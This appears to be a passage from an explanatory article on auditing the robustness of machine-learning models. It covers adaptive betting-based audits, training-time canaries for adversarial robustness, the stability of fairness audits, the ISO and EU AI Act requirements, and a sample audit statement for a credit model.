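An auditor who concentrates on difficult cases can't establish an average failure rate, because they will find more errors than ordinary users do. Importance sampling corrects for a similar bias, but only because the tester knows how probable each input is both in testing and in ordinary use. An auditor who follows hunches doesn't know these probabilities, so they can't calculate the weights needed for the correction.

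Zhou and colleagues therefore test for a *failure mode*, which they define as a subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of all inputs and whose average score is below a threshold. They set up two "dueling" hypotheses. The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. The auditor's hypothesis is that their search strategy will reach a failure mode within m cases and keep selecting failing subgroups from then on.

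The audit tries to reject both hypotheses by betting. Suppose the threshold is 85% accuracy and the auditor bets that the chosen subgroup has an accuracy of only 50%. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 3.3, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.59. Three wrong answers in a row raise the stake from 1 to 37, which is enough to reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that every large enough subgroup meets the threshold. If that hypothesis is true, the bets are not profitable on average however the subgroups are chosen, so the auditor may choose them freely, provided each test case is a random draw from the chosen subgroup.

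Rejecting the auditor's hypothesis means the model passes this particular audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject it before the budget runs out, because a search that has found nothing in 39 cases might succeed on the fortieth. After that point, the auditor bets that the chosen subgroups meet the threshold. The two hypotheses cannot both be true, so the audit keeps its 5% error rate without a correction for testing both. The audit can also end without rejecting either hypothesis.

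### When a pass implies robustness

A pass shows only that at least one subgroup the auditor chose after the budget ran out met the threshold. A weak auditor can easily pass a bad model. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass implies global robustness if the auditor's strategy is *asymptotically consistent*, meaning that it eventually settles on failing subgroups whenever a failure mode exists. This result holds only as the budget grows without limit.

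In principle, an auditor can meet this condition by sampling at random and learning the model's accuracy everywhere in the input space. But with 30 features and only a known limit on how fast the accuracy changes, Donoho lists this approximation problem as needing exponentially many evaluations. The theorem does not give a sufficient budget. The auditor would need good prior knowledge, or the failures would have to depend on only a few features.

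A model can also have "global robustness" and still have many rare failures. With ε at 5% and a threshold of 85%, a model could fail on 0.7% of all inputs and have no failure mode, because even a 5% subgroup containing all those failures would have an accuracy of 86%. The method is therefore suited to finding weaknesses that affect a sizeable group of users, but it cannot show that a failure probability is below one in a million.

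### How adaptive audits performed

Zhou and colleagues first used 448 science questions and simulated the accuracy of a model that did badly in chemistry. Their adaptive auditor retrained small neural networks after each answer to predict where the model was weakest. The best version also estimated the failure rate during the audit and spread its bets over different starting times, in case the search took time to find the weakness. It detected failure modes more often than audits with a sampling plan fixed in advance.

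An auditor who knew the weak area from the start needed only 15 to 25 answers. The fixed plans often passed faulty models because they rarely concentrated on the weak area. When the simulated model had no failure mode, no method reported one.

A second experiment audited a real system that used a language model to extract social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With a threshold of 83%, the system would pass on its overall score even though 11 categories fell below the threshold. The adaptive auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often without being given the accuracy of any category.

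These weaknesses were large. Chemistry made up 42% of the science questions, and every faulty model had a simulated accuracy of at most 77% on chemistry. The experiments show that a careful search can find such weaknesses with few annotations, but they do not test the search on small failure regions in high-dimensional spaces.

### Adversaries and planted canaries

A random test that finds no failures is weak evidence that a model will withstand an attacker who searches for them, because a failure can be very close to the original input and still be extremely rare among random samples. The auditor should first ask which fields an attacker can change. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) gives self-reported income and repayment amounts as examples of fields that attackers can manipulate, and date of birth and account age as examples of fields they cannot.

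This can reduce the dimension enough to make a systematic search possible. If an applicant controls only three of the 30 fields, a grid with 100 values per field takes a million runs. The auditor still needs a smoothness bound to rule out failures between the grid points and has to repeat the search for each applicant.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* looks for the weakest cases by changing the training data. The auditor creates *canaries* by picking training images that seem close to the decision boundary and relabelling each as the most likely wrong class. After training a model on the altered data, the auditor takes the canaries whose false labels the model has learned and checks whether a small change to the image makes the model predict the correct class.

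The next table gives results for three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with canaries making up 1% of the training images. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly under attack. All attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Attack success on ordinary images | Canaries that learned the false label | Of those, restored by a small change |
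|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 51% | 37% | 67% | 91% |
| MART | 53% | 35% | 81% | 89% |
| TRADES | 50% | 39% | 98% | 64% |

The three methods have almost the same robust accuracy but differ clearly on the canaries. For Madry training, a change of only 4 steps restored 61% of the learned canaries. The audit also worked on randomised smoothing, where the average certified radius was 0.06 for canaries and 0.45 for ordinary images. It found weak guarantees but no violations, since no attack succeeded inside a certified radius.

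An attack on a canary pushes the model back towards the correct answer, which is probably easier than pushing it away, so the 91% and 37% are not directly comparable. In a comparison using TRADES, small changes restored the correct answer for 52% of the learned canaries even when the auditor had chosen both the images and the false labels at random, while attacks on ordinary images succeeded 39% of the time. Mislabelling may therefore account for about half the gap between ordinary images and the selected canaries.

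The audit also requires a new training run, so it tests a training method rather than the exact model in use. A bank that licenses its credit model from a vendor could not run the audit alone.

### When the audit itself is unstable

Small data errors can change an audit's result even if the model's decisions stay the same. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) studies audits that compare each person's outcome with those of the most similar people in the dataset. If errors in the data change who counts as similar, the fairness score can change too.

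Maity proves that a person's set of nearest neighbours stays the same if the gap between the distances to the farthest neighbour and the closest non-neighbour is more than four times the largest error in any record. The factor is four because errors in both records can change each distance by up to twice the largest error, and the neighbour's distance can grow by that much while the non-neighbour's shrinks by the same amount.

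Experiments on three standard datasets, covering income, bank marketing and criminal justice, agreed with the theory. Fairness scores varied more when more neighbours changed, and they were least stable on the criminal-justice data. Averaging over ten neighbours limits this variation. Scores range from 0 to 1, and replacing one neighbour changes a score by at most 0.1.

The guarantee would rarely apply to the credit model. With independent errors of up to 0.05 in each of 30 features, a typical error has a straight-line length of about 0.16, so the gap between the tenth and eleventh nearest neighbours would have to exceed 0.6. Among 10,000 applicants with independent, evenly spread features, that gap is typically about 0.01. The theorem does not imply that the verdict will change in such a case, but the auditor should repeat the fairness audit on perturbed data and report how much the scores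 vary.

### What standards and regulators ask for

In December 2025, ISO circulated a draft standard on statistical robustness testing that covers much of what an auditor needs to write down. It requires organisations to document the intended domain of use and the unusual conditions under test, to set and justify a threshold before the assessment, and to test meaningful combinations of perturbations. It recommends describing how varied and intense the perturbations are. It does not require a full probability distribution, a minimum sample size or a confidence level.

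Under the draft, a system counts as robust if its probability of violating the property is below the threshold. Without a rule about sample size, a test can pass models that are far above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is one in 1,000 and the tester makes 100 draws. A model with a failure probability of 1%, ten times the limit, has a 37% chance of producing no failures, which gives an estimate of zero.

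The European Union's AI Act is less specific. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of robustness, and providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires those instructions to also cover the level of robustness. The Act attaches no number to "appropriate", according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *What Article 15 actually asks for*. Article 9(8) requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. None of these articles sets a sample size or a confidence level.

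The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. The rules for the listed uses start to apply on 2 December 2027, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A European standard on accuracy and robustness could add detail, but DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists it as a draft.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 requirements. Of these, 43 were drawn from 74 studies and rated by 128 practitioners, and one was added afterwards. Under these requirements, a robustness claim should identify the system, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions and the acceptance criterion. The audit report should also cover limitations, remaining risks and what others need to reproduce the result. The list does not explicitly require a sample size or a confidence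 level, although an auditor could include both under reproducibility.

### An audit statement for the credit model

The following statement is for an imaginary audit that spreads 3 million draws over all 20,000 approved applicants. The test changes 23 of the 30 features, recomputes three that are ratios, and leaves four fixed.

> The auditor tested version 4.2 of the credit model on all 20,000 applicants whom the bank approved in 2025. A failure is a refusal caused by errors in an approved applicant's data. For each applicant, the auditor drew 150 independent sets of errors from a distribution fitted to 2,000 rechecked records. Errors that occur together in those records also occur together in the test. The auditor fixed the distribution and the number of draws in advance, reported every run and withheld the draws from the vendor. None of the 3 million changed applications led to a refusal.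 With 95% confidence, the average failure probability over these applicants is below one in a million. At the same confidence, fewer than 20 of them have a failure probability above one in 1,000, and none has one above 2%. For future applicants from the same population, a separate 95% bound on the average failure probability is 3 in 20,000. All these bounds assume the fitted distribution. They do not cover types of error missing from the rechecked records, any one of which could affect up to about 0.15% of records. The test does not rule out failures or cover applicants who deliberately falsify their data, and its results apply only to version 4.2.
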